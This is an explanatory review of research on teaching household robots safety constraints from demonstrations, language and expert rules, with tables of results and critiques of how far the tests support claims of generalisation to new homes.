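Instead of measuring tilt or position directly, a robot can follow *keypoints*, which are small recognisable spots on objects, such as the rim and base of a mug. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, learn constraints on keypoints from video with depth:

1. Existing vision models outline each object, choose keypoints inside the outline and follow them through the video. The depth measurements turn them into positions in space.
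2. A network learns how the points move when the demonstrator or robot acts.
3. The program lists candidate limits. A keypoint $p$ may have to stay at least a distance $d$ from the centre $c$ of some object, so that $\|p-c\|\ge d$, or the line between two keypoints may have to stay close to vertical.
4. The KKT conditions determine the distances and angles, and the program drops candidates that never affected the demonstrations.

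This corresponds to the second form of the laptop lesson, since the limit moves with the object. The method also learns when each limit applies. From a video of a person pouring from a mug, with no labels marking where one stage ended and the next began, it learned that the mug must stay upright on the way to the container and after pouring, and must stay near the container while pouring.

The table compares it with three other methods in simulation. Each figure is the share of trials that passed a check against the true obstacle.

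| Simulated task | Keypoint constraints | Copying the demonstrated point movements | Limits proposed by a vision-language model | Learned reward without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving past an obstacle | 100% | 99.7% | 60.8% | 7.0% |
| Arm carrying a cup | 100% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| Two arms pulling a rope past an obstacle | 92% | not run | 24% | 82% |

The learned reward did badly with the car and the cup and never reached the goal with the rope, which supports keeping constraints separate from the reward. The advantage over the other two methods is smaller than the team's main measure suggests. That measure is how often a robot kept the clearance inferred from the demonstrations, which the copying method did in only 18% of the car trials. But a car that passes an obstacle slightly closer than the demonstrator did isn't necessarily unsafe.

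In these trials, "unseen" meant new starting positions with the same objects as the demonstrations. The physical tests had only five or six trials per task. All succeeded, but five successful trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

A limit measured from an object's centre would also transfer poorly to objects of a different size. If a laptop is 36 cm wide and people keep the mug 30 cm from its edge, the robot learns to keep the mug 48 cm from the laptop's centre. For a television 120 cm wide, that limit would let the mug pass over the set, up to 12 cm inside its edge.

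Tracking errors also affect the learned clearance. In a test with the simulated car's task, random keypoint errors of 1 cm shifted it by about 1.5 cm, and errors of 10 cm shifted it by about 12 cm. Losing half the observations had little effect, because the program could fill the gaps from neighbouring frames.

### Constraints in words

Keypoints don't show that a console is electronic, but a constraint in words can draw on what a pretrained model already associates with "console" or "electronics". The filter of Tabbara and colleagues does this by passing the camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle" through the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$. It then uses the resulting 2,048-dimensional vector to judge each action.

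In two simulated tasks, picking up a block and wiping a table, the team replaced the milk box, wine bottle and black book from training with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. In each scene, the sentence named one object as forbidden and did not mention another. The robot's ordinary controller then steered it toward both objects in turn.

| Task | Objects | Robot touched the forbidden object | Robot touched the allowed object |
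|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | from training | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | new | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | from training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | new | 56% | 70% |

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter can generalise to constraints it wasn't trained on, but their results for moving a block support this only weakly. With familiar objects, the robot touched allowed objects more often than forbidden ones by 48 percentage points. With new objects the gap was only 8 points, which is four scenes if the test used 50, as the team's main comparison did. The filter barely distinguished the unfamiliar object it had to protect from the one the robot was allowed to touch.

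The results were better when the sentence told the robot what to grasp. In training, the robot had to stack blocks of fixed colours in a given order. When two of three blocks had new colours, it kept to the order in 82% of trials, about the same as with the training colours. With four blocks, new colours lowered the figure from 64% to 44%. When cylinders in new colours replaced the two blocks, it was 72%.

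The scene layout and the kinds of constraint stayed the same throughout. The team trained the filter to avoid a named object or grasp a named block, not to follow a rule such as "keep liquids away from electronics." The new objects were new to the filter, but $\pi_{0.5}$'s own training data probably included similar ones.

*From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a system for mobile robots that handles more kinds of sentence, including ones about buffer zones, spatial relations such as "beneath", and the robot's speed. A simpler filter that draws a box around the named object can't express most of these. The constraint for the console requires this wider vocabulary because the robot must protect the space above the console but can ignore the space below.

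### Rules from experts, predicates from images

A robot may be better at recognising the parts of a rule than at learning the rule itself. In *first-order logic*, those parts are *predicates*, statements with blanks such as "the robot is holding $x$" or "$x$ is close to $y$". Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, have experts write the rules, and their system, NeuPro, learns only to judge the predicates from images:

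1. An existing model finds the objects named in the rules.
2. A small network estimates how likely each statement is, for example 0.9 for "the robot is holding the scissors" and 0.8 for "the scissors are close to the person".
3. The program multiplies the estimates that a rule joins with "and", which gives 0.72 for the danger. If several objects could break the rule, it takes roughly the highest result.
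4. It compares this result with a person's label for the whole rule, and adjusts the network.

Labelling whole rules takes much less work than labelling every statement in every image, but it doesn't show which statement was wrong. If the person labels the scissors image safe because the scissors are far from anyone, training also lowers the correct estimate that the robot is holding them. Other images of the robot holding scissors next to someone have to correct this.

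NeuPro classified images from seven kinds of robot scene, including objects near a table edge, above a laptop or pointing at a person. Its accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% across the seven, and was 92% when one system handled them all. Separate classifiers trained for each kind of scene reached 79% to 98%. Two small vision-language models reached about 50% over the whole set, even when their instructions included the rules.

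The test most relevant to the console varied the object held above a laptop. A cup or another hard object counted as unsafe, and a towel counted as safe. NeuPro was always right, while one of the vision-language models, Qwen3.5, classified every hard object as safe. NeuPro had an advantage because someone had supplied it with the background knowledge that a cup is hard and a towel is soft.

NeuPro could also use a predicate learned in one task, such as "close to", in a different task, and predicates learned with some objects worked on others. Ye and colleagues report high accuracy in both cases. The tests were small, with five images per predicate in the basic accuracy test. They measured only whether the system judged still images correctly, and no robot acted on its judgements.

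This division of labour would suit a constraint such as "no liquid above electronics", because a person can write and check the rule while the robot learns to recognise what the rule refers to. But someone must already know the rule. Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage and argue that the responsible institution should always decide what counts as safe.

A robot with a long list of rules also needs to know which ones apply in the current scene. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a model that chooses from 93 candidate rules. After training on 50 tabletop scenes, it chose better in 50 new ones than a program that looked for rules similar in meaning to the task. But it still missed many rules that applied, and each missed rule could mean a missed hazard.

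### What was new in each test

Some tests change the robot instead of the scene. In *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026), a keypoint-based policy ran on a second arm with only the model of the robot's body changed. It succeeded in 75% of trials without constraints and 68% with them. The constraints came from a written task description, so a program could recalculate how the new arm should satisfy them. A limit learned from how one robot brakes would be harder to transfer.

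Cho and colleagues transferred a temporal-logic rule about keeping a peg in steady contact from simulation to a physical arm. The arm followed the rule in new peg-in-hole settings, but they report no success rate for this.

| What the robot carried over | What was new | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt, distance or force limit, separated from the task | Start and goal positions, two objects, wall curves | Kind of task, robot |
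| Distances and angles between keypoints | Starting positions | Objects, task, robot |
| Sentence about an object | Three objects, colours and shapes of blocks | Layout, kinds of constraint, robot |
| Predicates | Objects, and tasks with the same predicates | Rules written by experts |
| Ability to choose from a list of rules | Tabletop scenes and task instructions | Some of the rules |
| Constraints from a written description | Robot arm | Tasks |
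| Temporal-logic rule about contact | Peg-in-hole settings | Task |

None of the tests used a new building, and most changed only one or two things at a time. Moving to another flat changes the positions, objects, layout, lighting and residents at once, so success in these tests doesn't show that a constraint would still work there.

### Unknown objects and missing features

When a constraint doesn't fit the new home, the right response depends on what is missing. The 30 cm limit, for example, refers to a laptop the new home doesn't have. Tabbara and colleagues created a similar mismatch by telling their robot to grasp a "cube" of a given colour when the blocks were cylinders. The robot grasped the blocks in the right order in 64% of trials, probably by relying on colour. They leave open whether the filter should then refuse or use the closest match.

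Extending a prohibition to a similar object is often the safer choice. A robot that treats the console like a laptop protects it and, at worst, makes a needless detour. Extending a permission this way can be dangerous. If the family lets the robot put one pan in the oven, the robot shouldn't assume it can do the same with a similar pan that has a plastic handle.

The robot may also see an object but be unable to tell something it needs to know, such as whether a closed cup is full. Tsai and colleagues argue that it should treat the fact as unknown instead of assuming the situation is safe. It should look from another angle or ask, and until it knows, keep to a constraint that would be safe either way.

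A rule-based system can easily treat an unfamiliar object as safe. Suppose NeuPro is 90% sure that the robot is holding a vase and 90% sure that the vase is above the console, but has no information about whether vases are hard. If the program treats missing information as false, the estimated danger is zero. If it assigns a probability of 50% instead, the estimate is about 40%, far above the 2% threshold for the laptop. Ye and colleagues concede that NeuPro can miss a violation when its background knowledge lacks an object's properties or when it doesn't detect the object.

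The worst case is a missing feature, as when the robot's cameras can't tell a hot pan from a cold one. Tsai and colleagues name voltage, contamination and sharpness as other properties that cameras often can't detect. For these, the robot needs another sensor or a person to tell it.

### The price of caution

A robot that treated every unknown object as dangerous would be of little use in its first days in a new home. If it fails to recognise one object in ten, and a typical route passes eight, about 57% of routes will include at least one unknown object, and on each of those the robot would have to go round, stop or ask.

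The filter also works less well when it has to avoid many objects. In Tabbara and colleagues' tests, the arm often jittered in front of a forbidden object without advancing. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the arm sometimes steered away from one and hit the other.

How cautious a robot should be around an unknown object depends on the worst thing the object could be. By the earlier estimates, passing close to a child with a hot pan is as bad as 20 detours, while passing close to a laptop with coffee is about as bad as one. A robot carrying coffee past an unidentified box therefore gains little or nothing from a detour, even if the box is certainly electronic.

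If the robot is carrying the pan past a blanket that has a 10% chance of covering a sleeping child, a close pass is as bad as 2 detours on average, so going round is better. Looking from the other side first may be better still. If looking is a third as bad as a detour, and the robot then has to go round only one time in ten, this option is as bad as about 0.43 detours on average.

Answering the robot's questions can also take little time if it asks each one only once. In a home with 100 objects near its routes, it would need to ask about ten of them on the first day and store the answers. Someone still has to tell it when a new object arrives or the contents of a familiar one change.

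### From test scenes to real homes

In a position paper that reports no experiments, Tsai and colleagues want two properties to hold throughout an interaction, in addition to constraints that transfer. *Protection validity* means that the robot's constraints still express what needs protecting in the current situation, including its history. *Protection viability* means that the robot still has a way to satisfy them.

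Their main example shows how hard validity is to achieve. The robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can stay far from the pitcher and still drag it off the table. A constraint on the distance between keypoints would not prevent this, and neither would the instruction "avoid the pitcher". A predicate such as "is attached to" could, if someone had included it.

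NeuPro also doesn't account for earlier events, because it evaluates one image at a time. The temporal-logic rules can represent those events, but the robot still has to verify them. For example, if the robot has wiped up paint with a cloth, starting to rinse the cloth doesn't prove that the cloth is clean.

Viability depends on what the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3° and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted only 5.3°. Qiu and colleagues' planner partly addresses viability by adding a margin to each learned distance for its prediction errors, but the 30 cm limit contains no information about how gently a full mug must stop.

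There is some physical evidence for constraints that depend on context. Tsai and colleagues report that a safety filter restricted an arm differently when it carried a dry sponge than when it carried a cup of water. CORE infers rules for a four-legged robot from camera images. In 30 physical trials, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. This suggests that recognition is weaker than enforcement, although the robot was navigating and had not learned the rules from people's behaviour.

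Tsai and colleagues suggest tests that keep the request and the objects fixed and change only the fact that matters, such as whether the cord is caught. NeuPro's comparison of cups and towels above a laptop is close to this design. Tsai and colleagues also propose a yearly competition in a controlled physical arena with realistic household tasks.

Researchers have already deployed robots' task skills in real homes. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how $\pi_{0.5}$ and its predecessor work in messy kitchens and bedrooms, and warns that benchmark success doesn't establish household safety. A search of robotics preprints found no test of a learned safety constraint in a real home that was new to the robot. The search didn't cover news reports or company documents, so it may have missed an unpublished or commercial test.

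Such a test would need many homes, because repeated trips past the same shelf provide little evidence about shelves in other homes. If a robot missed no hazard in ten randomly chosen homes, it could still miss hazards in up to 26% of homes, at 95% confidence. As with the clean trips, lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 homes without a missed hazard.
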